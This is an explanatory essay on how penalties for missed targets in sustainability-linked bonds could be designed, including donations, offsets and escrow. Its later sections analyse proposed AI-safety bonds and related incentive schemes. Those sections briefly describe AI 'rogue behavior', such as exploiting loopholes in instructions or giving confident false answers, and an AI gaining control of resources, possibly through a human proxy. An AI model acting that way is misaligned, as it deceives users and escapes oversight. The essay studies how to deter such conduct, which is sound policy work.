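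The donation may even be the harsher penalty. Since the start of 2026, American companies have been able to deduct only the part of their charitable gifts above 1% of taxable income. A company with $2 billion of taxable income cannot deduct its first $20 million of gifts, so a $1.25 million donation could cost it the full $1.25 million. It might avoid this by arguing that a payment required by a loan contract is a business expense, not a gift.

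In Spain, a penalty paid to charity could cost the borrower less after tax than the same amount of extra interest. Companies there can't deduct donations from profits, but they can generally subtract 40% of a qualifying donation from their tax bill. A €1 million donation would then cost €600,000, while €1 million of interest would cost €750,000 at the standard 25% tax rate. The donation would have to meet the legal conditions, and a payment that a lender can demand may not count as a gift. A lender that wants the penalty to hurt the borrower financially should therefore set its size based on the after-tax cost in the borrower's country.

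### Gifts that cost the company little

A more serious weakness is that the company might have made the gift anyway. Suppose it gives away $5 million a year and owes a penalty of $1.25 million. If it counts part of its usual giving as the penalty, it pays nothing extra and charities as a whole gain nothing. The contract could require it to give $6.25 million in total, but a company that expected to miss its target might cut its ordinary donations beforehand to lower the baseline. Its average giving in the years before it issued the debt would be a fairer baseline, because the company can no longer change it. Naming a recipient that the company has never supported would also help.

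A company's gift to its own foundation may be additional but still leave the money under the company's control. The foundation's trustees may be the company's directors, and it may fund projects the company would like its name on. Such a gift is only partly a penalty if the test is whether the issuer really pays. The Chancery Lane wording lets the borrower pick the charity, so it would need to exclude such foundations explicitly.

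Donating to a charity can bring a company good publicity, even if the charity is independent. A company that pays for a school, for example, can expect its chief executive to be photographed at the opening. If that publicity replaces $400,000 of advertising, a $1.25 million donation costs the company only $850,000 overall. An ordinary step-up brings no such benefit. The contract could require the company to state, whenever it mentions the gift, that it paid because it missed a target, which would probably discourage most companies from mentioning it.

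Penalty payments also affect the recipient's incentives. A charity with an income of $3 million that started receiving another $1.25 million a year would depend on the penalty for almost 30% of its budget. An environmental group might then be less willing to criticise the company's emissions, and a company free to choose the recipient would have reason to pick a group whose criticism it feared. GPE's arrangement avoids part of this problem by paying charities the same amount whether the target is met or missed. Paying into an endowment, which spends only its investment income, would also make a recipient less dependent on each year's result.

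The Islamic banks' practice suggests that the loan's agent or the bond's paying agent could collect the penalty with the interest and pass it to a recipient named in the contract. The company could not count an old gift as the penalty, because the money would leave its account on the interest date, and the contract could treat non-payment like any other missed payment. Naming the recipient at the outset would also spare lenders from vetting charities after each miss, which was Norton Rose Fulbright's main concern.

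## Penalties spent on carbon offsets or held in escrow

Some issuers have promised to buy carbon offsets after a missed target instead of giving to charity. An offset is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody else avoided emitting or removed from the air. Buying offsets seems a better match for a missed emissions target than donating to a football school, because the money goes towards the same kind of benefit the company failed to deliver. How much the purchase achieves depends on how the contract sets the amount and whether the certificates represent real reductions.

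### A fixed sum or a matching tonnage

In January 2021, New World Development, a Hong Kong property company, sold $200 million of 3.75% notes due in 2031 and promised that by mid-2026 its rental properties in the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macau and nearby cities in Guangdong) would run entirely on renewable energy. If it failed, it would buy carbon offsets worth a fixed 25 basis points a year from 2027 until the notes matured, according to Clifford Chance (2021), which advised the banks on the sale. On the full $200 million, that is $500,000 a year, or about $2 million in total.

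If Precious Shipping, a Thai owner of dry bulk ships, misses its emissions target, it must buy carbon credits or energy certificates equivalent to the shortfall, according to CAREC's *Innovations in Green Finance and Market Development* (2025), a presentation from a workshop on Asian bond markets. The company aims to cut its emissions from 7.55 grams of carbon dioxide per tonne-nautical mile in 2019 to 4.64 grams at the end of 2034. CGIF, the Asian Development Bank trust fund that guaranteed the debt, describes two tranches of 680 million baht each, repayable after five and ten years (CGIF, 2024).

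Calculating the purchase requires converting grams per tonne-mile into tonnes. If the fleet emitted 5 grams per tonne-mile and covered 100 billion tonne-miles in the year, the gap of 0.36 grams would come to 36,000 tonnes. Buying energy certificates also requires a conversion rate, since a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity does not correspond to any fixed amount of fuel burned at sea.

A more basic problem is that the bonds should mature before the company is tested. Precious Shipping issued them in October 2024, so even the ten-year tranche should fall due about two months before the test date of 31 December 2034. Unless the contract also sets an earlier test or keeps the promise binding after repayment, the promise will lapse before the result is known.

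The two formulas can produce very different payments. If General Mills had emitted 0.69 million tonnes in 2025, slightly less than in 2019, it would have missed its target by 100,000 tonnes, and its step-up would have run for five and a half years.

| Penalty for a 100,000-tonne shortfall | Cost per year | Cost over 5½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Matching offsets at $5 a tonne | $500,000 | $2.75 million |
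| Step-up of 25 basis points on $500 million | $1.25 million | $6.875 million |
| Matching offsets at $50 a tonne | $5 million | $27.5 million |

At $12.50 a tonne, offsets matching the shortfall cost the same as the step-up. The average price in the voluntary market was a little over $6 in 2024, according to Ecosystem Marketplace, which surveys offset traders. The table assumes the company has to cover the shortfall every year. If the contract required only a single purchase, offsets at $5 a tonne would cost $500,000 in total, about 7% of the step-up.

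If the penalty is a fixed sum, a company pays as much for missing its target by one tonne as by 200,000. A company that is almost on target has a strong reason to close the gap, but one that is far behind has no reason to reduce its shortfall. A matching formula charges for every tonne missed, so even a company that is certain to miss can save money by missing by less. The formula also gives the company a reason to buy the cheapest certificates it can find, whereas with a fixed sum, a lower price only means more certificates for the same money.

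### New World's bond after its debt troubles

GlobalCapital called New World's design an "environmental win-win" in 2021 and wanted other issuers to copy it. IFR's *New World breaks new ESG ground* put the pricing about 5 basis points below fair value, so investors did not demand extra yield for the design.

New World then ran into serious financial trouble. It bought back some of the notes at $760 per $1,000 of face value, according to BondbloX's *NWD Completes $610mn Buyback of Dollar Bonds*. In November 2025 it offered to swap several of its dollar bonds, including the sustainability-linked notes, for new securities, and some holders stood to lose up to half their principal (Bloomberg Law's *New World Plans $1.9 Billion Debt Swap With Creditor Haircuts*, 2025). Investors exchanged about $2.53 billion of old securities for about $1.36 billion of new ones, according to Sidley (2025), a law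 firm that worked on the deal.

New World Development's *Announcement of final results for the Expiration Date* records that only $65.785 million of the sustainability-linked notes remained by 2 December 2025. A 0.25% penalty on that amount would be about $164,000 a year, or roughly $660,000 over four years. The possible penalty had shrunk by two-thirds before the test date, without any vote to waive it.

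Buying back a $1,000 note for $760 saved the company $240 of principal and at most $10 of offsets, so it plainly did not retire the notes to escape the penalty. An ordinary step-up would also have shrunk with the buyback. But a holder who sells a step-up bond gives up a claim to extra interest and can ask for a better price in return, whereas nobody bargained on behalf of the offsets.

New World Development's *Sustainable Finance* reports that the company also sold a HK$1.5 billion bond in February 2021. If that bond carries the same clause and investors still hold all of it, it would add about $480,000 a year, nearly three times what is left on the dollar notes.

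Moody's Ratings' *New World Development Company Limited Second Party Opinion* (2026), published a month before the test date, found no material progress towards the target and expected the company to rely mainly on buying renewable energy certificates. The target covers about 43% of the floor area of the commercial rental properties that New World manages. The company revised the list of covered properties in March 2026, and New World Development's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Framework* (2026) lets it change the scope or the target again if its property business changes materially.

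So New World could probably meet its target by buying renewable energy certificates, and would have to buy carbon offsets if it missed. Suppose the properties use 100,000 megawatt-hours a year. With $200 million of notes outstanding, the company could pay up to $20 per megawatt-hour for a year's certificates before spending more than the $2 million it would owe in offsets. With $65.8 million outstanding, that limit falls to about $6.60. No outlet appears to have reported whether the company met the target in June 2026.

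The remaining notes are still exposed to New World's finances. The company's October 2026 exchange offer covered only notes due in 2027 and 2028, according to 信報財經新聞's *新世界發展啟動3項美元票據交換要約* ("New World Development launches exchange offer for three US dollar notes"). In November it proposed raising HK$24.9 billion from shareholders to cut its debt (EconoTimes' *New World Development Proposes $3.17 Billion Rights Issue*). If the company went bankrupt, bondholders could claim their principal and interest, but nobody would have an obvious claim to the offsets, because the company does not owe the purchase to anyone in particular.

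### How much reduction an offset buys

The number of offsets a project can sell depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. A forest owner who is paid not to cut down trees has to estimate how many they would otherwise have cut. A high estimate gives the seller more offsets to sell and the buyer a lower price, so neither has much reason to question it.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined studies of projects that had produced almost a fifth of all credits issued by then. It estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The figure was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a powerful industrial greenhouse gas, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for more efficient cookstoves. Wind farms in China and improved forest management in the United States produced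 no statistically significant reductions.

These projects were not a random sample, and newer crediting rules may do better. But a later review, *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), found that widely used programmes still overstate their effect, often by a factor of five to ten or more.

New World's framework requires offsets from reputable sources such as the Swiss certifier Gold Standard and China's national scheme. This gives only limited protection. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, estimated that the cookstove projects they sampled had issued about nine times too many credits. The figure was only about 1.5 times under a Gold Standard method that measures fuel use directly. A contract should therefore specify the method as well as the certifier.

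If 16% of General Mills' offsets had been real, 100,000 certificates would have covered only 16,000 tonnes of its shortfall. Covering all of it would have required 625,000 certificates and cost $3.1 million a year instead of $500,000, or about $31 per real tonne.

Cheap offsets can also make it less expensive for the company to miss the target than to meet it. Suppose it could cut the missing 100,000 tonnes of emissions for $40 a tonne, or $4 million a year. If offsets cost $5 each, it saves $3.5 million a year by missing the target and buying them instead. If they cost $50, making the cuts is cheaper. Under a matching formula, the company pays for one offset for each tonne it misses by, so it has no financial reason to make cuts that cost more per tonne than an offset.

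A low price for missing a target may even do more harm than no price. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now regarded lateness as something they could buy. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a company that buys offsets can also announce that it has made up for the missed target, which might make the miss easier to defend to its board and customers.

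A contract could limit this by setting a minimum price. If the minimum were $50 a tonne and the company found acceptable offsets for $20, it would pay the remaining $30 a tonne to a named climate fund. The contract should also stop the company from buying offsets from its own subsidiaries, or from counting the offsets it buys towards its other climate targets.

### Who holds the money and who gets it

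A practical weakness of both offsets and donations is that the issuer keeps the money until it has to pay. Escrow deals with this by giving the money to a neutral party, usually a bank, which releases it according to rules fixed in advance.

When a bank holds the penalty in escrow, the contract still has to name who eventually gets the money. If bondholders get it after a miss, they benefit from the miss just as they would under a step-up. If the money goes back to the issuer whatever happens, the issuer faces hardly any penalty.

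Few sustainability-linked contracts seem to use escrow. Ul Haq and Doumbia listed the penalties in 203 early bonds and found none held in escrow. The later count by Feldhütter and colleagues has no escrow category, although its 33 "complex" bonds could include one. Loan terms are mostly private, and no sustainability-linked loan with a full escrow account appears to be public. The nearest published examples are the loans that Norton Rose Fulbright described, in which the borrower puts the extra interest into an agreed green project. Some proposals for AI-related bonds would put investors' principal in escrow, but the accounts considered here hold only the issuer's money.

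### A deposit returned on success

In the simplest version, the issuer pays the penalty into the escrow account when it sells the bond and gets it back if it meets the target. General Mills, for example, might have deposited $6.1 million in October 2021, the amount its step-up would have been worth to bondholders after a miss. If it had met the target in 2025, it would have got the money back in April 2026, four and a half years after the deposit.

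The cost of escrow depends mainly on who earns the interest. If the company gets the interest, it loses only the difference between its borrowing rate and the rate the account pays. If it borrows at 4% and the account pays 3%, it loses 1% of $6.1 million, or $61,000 a year, plus the bank's fee. If the interest goes to someone else, the company loses the full 4%, or $244,000 a year.

| Issuer's position | Cost per year | Cost over 4½ years |
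|---|---|---|
| Borrows at 4%, keeps interest of 3% | $61,000 | $275,000 |
| Borrows at 4%, receives no interest | $244,000 | $1.1 million |
| Borrows at 10%, keeps interest of 3% | $427,000 | $1.9 million |

The issuer bears these costs even if it meets its target. For a strong company that keeps the interest, the deposit costs about 1.2 basis points a year on a $500 million bond. A company that borrows at 10% pays seven times as much. It would lose about $1.9 million while the deposit was locked up, slightly more than the $1.8 million it would expect to pay in penalties if it had a 30% chance of missing its target. So deposits are cheapest for the companies that are most likely to pay their penalties even without one.

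In return, the issuer can't avoid the penalty by refusing to pay. If the contract keeps the deposit in place until the test date, the issuer can't avoid the penalty by repaying the bond early either.

A deposit also offers more protection in bankruptcy. Under American law, a bankrupt company's creditors can generally claim escrowed money only to the extent that the company had a right to get it back. If the company has missed its target, the named recipient should therefore receive the deposit. With an ordinary promise, the recipient would be an unsecured creditor and might collect a small fraction of what it was owed. A court can still delay the payment from escrow, or reverse a deposit that the company made shortly before it went bankrupt.

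The issuer could buy a guarantee from an insurer instead of depositing cash. At an annual premium of 1%, a $6.1 million guarantee would also cost $61,000. The insurer would have money at risk if the issuer missed its target, although it would normally have the right to recover its payment from the issuer. Unlike most other parties to these contracts, the insurer would have reason both to check the issuer's progress and to want it to succeed.

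### What happened to deposits in mining

Mining regulators have used deposits of this kind for decades. Under a 1977 American law, a coal company must post security before it starts digging, and the regulator can use that security to restore the land if the company doesn't. The regulator can return up to 60% of the security once the company has filled and graded the site, and more as plants grow back. It returns the final part at least five years later, or ten in dry regions. Most companies post insurers' guarantees instead of cash.

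The regulator's most common problem has been deposits that are too small. Appalachian Voices (2021), an environmental group, estimated in *Repairing the Damage* that restoring the unreclaimed land at coal mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion. The states held about $3.8 billion in bonds, or between 39% and 51% of the cost. Many of the companies will finish the work themselves, so taxpayers will not necessarily have to pay the whole difference. But the companies most likely to abandon a mine also have the least money to make up a shortfall.

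The gap has been larger in Canada, where Alberta's auditor general reported in 2015 that the province held about C$1.6 billion in security against an estimated C$20.8 billion of clean-up costs, mostly for oil sands mines. Alberta's rules counted the value of oil still in the ground as security, so companies with large reserves had to deposit very little.

Regulators have also accepted fixed amounts that have little to do with the cost of the work. West Virginia, for example, capped its site bonds at $5,000 an acre and relied on a shared fund to cover the rest. Raising a deposit later is difficult because demanding more cash may bankrupt an already weak company.

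Some states let large coal companies promise to pay without depositing anything. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming held $411 million of these promises and settled for a priority claim of $61 million. The state avoided a loss because a successor company took over the mines and replaced the promises with outside guarantees. Wyoming would have been much safer holding $411 million in cash.

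There is good evidence that posting security changes behaviour. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied small oil and gas producers in Texas after the state began to require bonds or similar financial security. The producers' environmental records improved substantially. Some reduced their output, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

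The comparison suggests that a sustainability-linked deposit could work, but only if it is large enough. Mining regulators at least try to estimate the cost of repair, while the usual 25-basis-point penalty is a convention unrelated to that cost. At $50 a tonne, a year of the General Mills penalty would have paid for only a quarter of the 100,000-tonne shortfall.

### A disputed penalty held until a verifier decides

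Escrow can also hold a penalty while the parties dispute whether the issuer owes it. Repsol chose to pay when its two methods of measuring carbon intensity gave opposite results, but it could have insisted on the more favourable method and kept the money during the dispute. An escrow clause would have required it to pay each instalment of the €1.625 million annual step-up into an account until an independent engineer chose between the methods.

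Whoever wins the dispute should receive both the deposit and the interest on it. Otherwise the issuer could profit from delay by earning interest on money it owed. The cost to an honest issuer is small. If Repsol had deposited a full year's step-up for six months, at the same 1% difference between borrowing and deposit rates, it would have lost about €8,000, probably less than the engineer's fee.

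If the issuer went bankrupt during the dispute and the engineer then found that the issuer had missed the target, the deposited money should go to the recipient, though the bankruptcy court might insist on reviewing the engineer's decision first. The recipient would have only an unsecured claim to any instalments the issuer had not yet deposited.

This is the cheapest version because the account is needed only if there is a dispute. But it doesn't help if the issuer repays the bond before the test date or has no money left when the penalty falls due.

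### Money locked away for repairs

In the remaining version, the issuer pays into the escrow account after a miss and can withdraw the money for work towards the missed target. A food company might use it to replace gas boilers with electric ones. Nobody profits from the miss, and the penalty goes directly towards the emissions cut that investors wanted.

This may be barely a penalty, because the company ends up with new boilers. The size of the penalty depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If General Mills had already planned to spend $1.25 million on boilers, paying for them from the account would have added only some paperwork and delay. If it had rejected the boilers because they would save only $900,000 in fuel, having to buy them would have cost it $350,000. The full $1.25 million is a penalty only if the work is worth nothing to the company.

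A company that can choose the project will look for one close to the first case, so the objection is mostly right about deterrence. It is a weaker criticism of what the money achieves, because even the rejected boilers would cut emissions, while a step-up paid to bondholders might not.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has faced the same problem in settlements that let polluters pay for an environmental project in place of part of a fine. Under its 2015 policy, the project could not be something the law already required, and the agency generally reduced the fine by no more than 80 cents for each dollar spent. The polluter still had to pay part of the fine in cash.

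A repair account could similarly release only half the cost of each project. To withdraw $1.25 million, General Mills would have had to spend $2.5 million on projects. If the work saved 72% of its cost in fuel, as the boilers did, the company would have lost $700,000 instead of $350,000. The contract would also have to require an independent engineer to confirm that the project was not already in the company's plans.

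The company might then prefer to leave the money in the account, so the contract needs a deadline and a fallback recipient, such as a public climate fund. Interest would stay in the account and add to the repair budget. Naming a fallback recipient also helps in bankruptcy, because creditors could otherwise argue that unspent money in an account set up for the company's own projects belongs to the company. Payments the company had not yet made would be no safer than under an ordinary step-up.

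## Published proposals for bonds tied to AI safety

No AI developer appears to have issued debt whose cost depends on whether it keeps its safety commitments. Loan terms are often private, so such a deal could exist unnoticed. The publicly known terms depend instead on things such as chips, revenue and credit ratings. Researchers have proposed two kinds of bond tied to AI safety, but both work more like insurance than borrowing.

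### What AI developers' borrowing depends on now

Anthropic published many of its financing contracts when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The largest covers up to $42 billion of notes that the chip company Broadcom accepts in place of rent for its equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Lenders commonly protect themselves by charging more after a borrower breaks its financial promises, and no public report appears to link this clause to AI safety.

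The clause does show that an AI developer and its lender can agree on a large rate increase. Four percentage points is 16 times the usual SLB step-up, and Broadcom, the lender, would receive an extra $40 million a year in interest on $1 billion of notes.

Other deals follow the same pattern. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. DiMauro and Hoffman's *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (2026) reports that debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway came with a credit-rating provision. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the lenders and collateral for another set of chips that Anthropic will lease, but mentions no safety condition. OpenAI has a $520 million credit line from Bank of America, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million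 loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Companies in other industries have often linked such credit lines to sustainability targets.

Investors can also charge more interest because they worry about AI, even without a special clause. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, paid up to 6.65% on its first corporate bonds and up to 8.75% on $40 billion of later private borrowing. Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, attributes the difference to fears about AI. But investors set that premium when they lent the money, and SpaceX can't reduce it by keeping a particular promise.

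### How an AI Risk Bond would work

Both proposals adapt the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The investors' money sits in a separate account, usually for three to five years. If a disaster of a defined severity happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise the investors get it back, along with high interest for taking the risk. The market developed after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted many insurers in 1992. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) puts the amount outstanding in mid-2026 at $65.5 billion.

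In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose that AI developers issue similar bonds to cover harm from "rogue behavior". They define this as a documented departure from an AI system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or seriously misleading results. The developer would first specify what kind of event the bond covers and how severe it must be. An accredited auditor would then rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the trigger. Investors would decide what return they want and put their principal into escrow. If the event happened, some or all of the principal would go directly to the victims. Otherwise, investors would get it back with a return.

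Papyshev and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe the triggers, because they argue that nobody can list every way an AI system might misbehave and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Their examples include a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions and one that keeps giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. They do not explain who would check victims' claims or divide the money if it ran short.

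Since the developer cannot spend money held in escrow, an AI Risk Bond would not finance its chips or research. The paper describes the bond's yield as the developer's cost of capital, but the yield is closer to an insurance premium.

### How perceived risk enters the yield

The model considers an investor who can put one dollar into either a safe asset, which returns r, or the AI Risk Bond, which returns R if nothing triggers it and zero if something does. Investors dislike risk, so the model measures the value of an amount w as 1 − e^(−aw), where a higher a means a stronger dislike. If q is the chance of a trigger as investors see it, they are indifferent between the two investments when

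(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Competition pushes the bond's return to that point. The chance q comes from investors' beliefs about the AI system's overall impact, which can be good or bad. They expect an impact of μ, with a spread of s around it, and the bond pays victims if the impact falls to a negative threshold τ or below. The model assumes a bell-shaped logistic distribution, for which the odds of a trigger, q/(1 − q), equal e^((τ − μ)/s). Substituting this and rearranging gives the extra return investors require:

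R − r = −(1/a) × ln[1 − (e^(ar) − 1) × e^((τ − μ)/s)]

In the first row of the table, the safe asset returns 4%, so r = 1.04, and a = 1. On an arbitrary scale of impact, investors expect +2 with a spread of 3, and the trigger is −10. They see a 1.8% chance of a trigger and require a return of 7.4%. A return of 5.9% would cover their average loss, and the rest is payment for bearing risk. Each other row changes one number.

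| Case | Expected impact (μ) | Spread (s) | Trigger (τ) | Chance of a trigger | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Safer system | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| More predictable system | 2 | 2.4 | −10 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Trigger harder to reach | 2 | 3 | −13 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

On a $100 million bond, each change saves the developer about $2.2 million a year. The second and third rows show the paper's main results: investors accept a lower return if they think a system is safer, or if better disclosure makes them more certain about how it will behave. The fourth row shows a problem, because a developer can get the same saving by writing a trigger that is harder to reach. This does not make the system safer, and it leaves more victims without compensation.

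Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield if a trigger is too vague or too narrow. They are probably right about vague triggers, since investors could not tell when they might lose their money. But a narrow trigger makes a loss less likely, so under the paper's model investors would accept a lower yield. The paper relies on auditors to give weak triggers poor ratings. This would help if buyers followed the ratings without reading the terms, but investors who read them would see that the bond paid extra for less risk.

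The developer would pay the auditors, as companies pay credit rating agencies. To limit the conflict of interest, the paper suggests that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, that auditors sell no other services to the developers they rate, and that an oversight board review some of their reports.

The paper also says that the loss of principal would encourage developers to reduce risk. But investors would bear that loss, so a developer may have less to lose from an incident after selling the bond. The developer's next bond would cost more after an incident, which gives it some reason to reduce risk, but the model covers only investors' choices and does not test how a developer would respond.

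### Catastrophe bonds with a safety surcharge

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds for larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*) and could benefit if such a market developed.

A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold investors' money in safe assets. It would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge that rose or fell with the developer's score on a new Catastrophic Risk Index. An industry group or standards body could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities. A regulator could also require developers to issue the bonds as a condition of a licence.

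Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds want much more than their average loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so Reti and Weil add four to six times that loss and arrive at a coupon of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

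That would be a respectable size for a catastrophe bond, but it would create only a weak incentive. If a developer's share were $100 million of the $500 million, a surcharge of two percentage points would cost it $2 million a year. A 25-basis-point step-up on $42 billion of ordinary debt, the size of Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, would cost $105 million a year. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but for now AI developers' ordinary borrowing is a far larger base for a safety incentive.

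The surcharge would go to investors, which recreates part of the problem with SLBs. Suppose a developer's score worsens and its coupon rises from 10% to 12%, while the yearly chance of a total loss rises from 2% to 2.4%. A fund with $10 million of the bonds receives another $200,000 a year and loses another $40,000 on average. It may regard the difference as fair compensation for the added risk. But if the score fell because the developer filed a report late, with no change in risk, the fund would be $200,000 a year better off.

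Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a mandatory government programme that would cover AI developers' liability and charge them fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Trout recommends that the fees help to fund safety research, so no private investor would receive more because a developer had become more dangerous.

The bonds also need a trigger that everyone accepts. Reti and Weil consider court awards, which would be accurate but slow, and measurable events, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some limit. A commenter on the article at AI Frontiers asked how that would work if a person acting for the AI held the resources in their own name. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of such a market to the lack of an accepted measurable trigger. For example, a service outage or a withdrawn model may have little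 relation to the amount of money lost.

Insurers also lack a long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the odds. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the US government terrorism insurance programme's yearly exercise, which combines war-gaming with underwriting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the whole sum in advance. It also says the bonds cannot replace setting standards and auditing companies. Reti and Weil's index would need those standards and audits before anyone could use it to set a surcharge.

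### Investors who lose when things go wrong

Apart from the surcharge, these bonds reverse the position of an SLB holder, who gains from a step-up after a missed target. The sums are also much larger. For an investor with $10 million in each kind of bond:

| Event | Effect on the investor |
|---|---|
| General Mills misses its emissions target | Gains about $122,000 |
| An AI developer's coupon rises from 10% to 12% | Receives $200,000 more a year, usually for more risk |
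| An AI catastrophe uses up all the collateral | Loses $10 million |

Investors in AI bonds might be able to influence a developer, whereas hurricane bond investors can't affect the weather. AI bond investors would have good reason to study the developer's safety practices before buying, and to refuse to buy the next bond if those practices got worse.

Investors would have less influence between bond sales, and few would find it worth paying for their own inspections. If investors together held $500 million of bonds with a fixed coupon, cutting the yearly chance of a total loss from 2% to 1% would save them $5 million a year on average. A fund with $10 million of the bonds would save only $100,000. A $1 million inspection that achieved this would be worth paying for as a group, but not for that fund alone. Both proposals therefore leave most of the monitoring to auditors.

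A coupon that tracked the risk closely would weaken investors' interest in safety even further. If the coupon were five times the average loss, halving the risk from 2% to 1% would cut it from 10% to 5%. The fund would give up $500,000 a year in interest to avoid an average loss of $100,000. An investor who dislikes risk might accept that trade, but would have little reason to press for it.

Some investors might prefer a catastrophe. Reti and Weil expect one to hit AI companies' shares as well, and suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of the bonds and has bet $20 million against AI shares. If a catastrophe wiped out the bonds and the shares fell by 60%, the fund would lose $10 million on the bonds and gain $12 million on the bet, leaving it $2 million ahead and in the position of an empty creditor.

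Repsol's SLB holders had a reason to argue that the company had missed its target, but investors in AI catastrophe bonds would have a reason to argue that the trigger had not been met. With $500 million at stake, they could spend $5 million on lawyers and break even if that reduced the chance of a payout by one percentage point. Victims would want the trigger read as broadly as possible. The developer might too, because the payout would reduce what it owed, although it might not want to admit publicly that its system had caused a catastrophe.

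Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow as soon as somebody detects a defined technical failure, and paying it out after a court confirms who is liable. That would stop investors from taking the money back while the case continued, but victims would still have to wait.

### Harm and broken commitments

In both proposals, investors normally lose their principal only after something has gone wrong in the world. A coupon linked to safety commitments would change earlier.

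Suppose a developer promises to let outside evaluators test each new model before release, and then releases one without testing. If nobody is hurt, investors in either bond get all their principal back, but under a safety-linked coupon the developer would still pay a penalty for breaking its promise. Conversely, a developer could keep every commitment and still cause a disaster because they did not cover the real danger. It would then pay no penalty under the coupon, while a catastrophe bond would at least provide money for victims.

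The surcharge Reti and Weil propose falls between the two. It could rise before any harm occurred if the index counted the missed test. But an index combines many measures, so a developer might offset the missed test with a better score on something else. A coupon tied to that one promise would not allow this.

Timing matters more for extreme risks than for hurricanes. Full collateral of $500 million would help the victims of a moderate accident, but it would cover only 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster, and no bond could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of them.

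### Rivals who share the bill

Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes charging an AI developer's rivals when it causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for. The idea comes from the American funds through which insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor. If damages were $300 billion and the responsible developer could pay only $100 billion, its rivals would cover the remaining $200 billion owed to the victims, divided according to how risky each rival was. A rival with a 30% share would pay $60 billion.

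Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety techniques with them. Friedman points out that competing large American law firms have formed mutual insurers to cover one another, and thinks AI developers might do the same. Rival developers also have the technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous shortcut, which most bondholders lack.

The main objection is that sharing the cost might make each developer less careful. Reti and Weil raise this about bonds that pay out when industry-wide losses pass a certain level. The objection is weaker against Friedman's basic design, in which the responsible developer still pays everything it can and its rivals cover only the rest of the victims' losses. But Friedman would also allow a fixed threshold. If rivals took over after the first $50 billion, the developer in the example would save $50 billion at their expense, and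 the objection would apply in full.

Riskiness is also hard to measure. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power and revenue from AI products, similar to the one American regulators use to charge banks for deposit insurance. Those two inputs mostly measure a developer's size. A developer that doubled its safety spending but stayed the same size would owe just as much, unless the formula also included evidence about its safety practices.

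### Paying whoever proves a violation

Extinction Bounties, a website on policies for deterring dangerous research, instead proposes rewarding informants. A law would impose very large fines for developing prohibited AI, and the first person to expose a violation would receive the whole fine. Developers would have to carry insurance against the fines, so insurers would audit them closely and raise premiums for those that looked risky. Like a safety-linked coupon, this fine-insured bounty would not depend on anyone being harmed.

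The arrangement pays for detection, unlike a donation to charity. An employee who knows that a developer has skipped a required test would have a strong reason to report it, and the developer could not easily pay everyone involved to stay quiet.

The reward also gives the informant a financial interest in the violation. Suppose an engineer notices that a colleague is about to start a prohibited training run. The engineer would earn nothing by giving a warning that prevents the violation, but could earn a fortune by waiting a week. The rule that only the first informant gets paid partly solves this, because an engineer who waits may lose the reward to someone else. It does not help if only one person knows, or if that person can cause the violation. A legislature could deny the reward to anyone who took part in the violation, but it would then lose some of the best-informed witnesses.

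Extinction Bounties says that the definition of the offence "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy". With rewards this large, a vague definition would invite speculative accusations against developers who had tried to comply, and insurers would struggle to price the risk of a violation. The site calls the international side the hardest part, since a developer could move to a country without the law.

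Even with a clear rule, insurers might not be effective at reducing AI risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in ways that encourage developers to reduce risk. According to a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), insurers have considerable room to improve safety, but many conditions would have to be met first.

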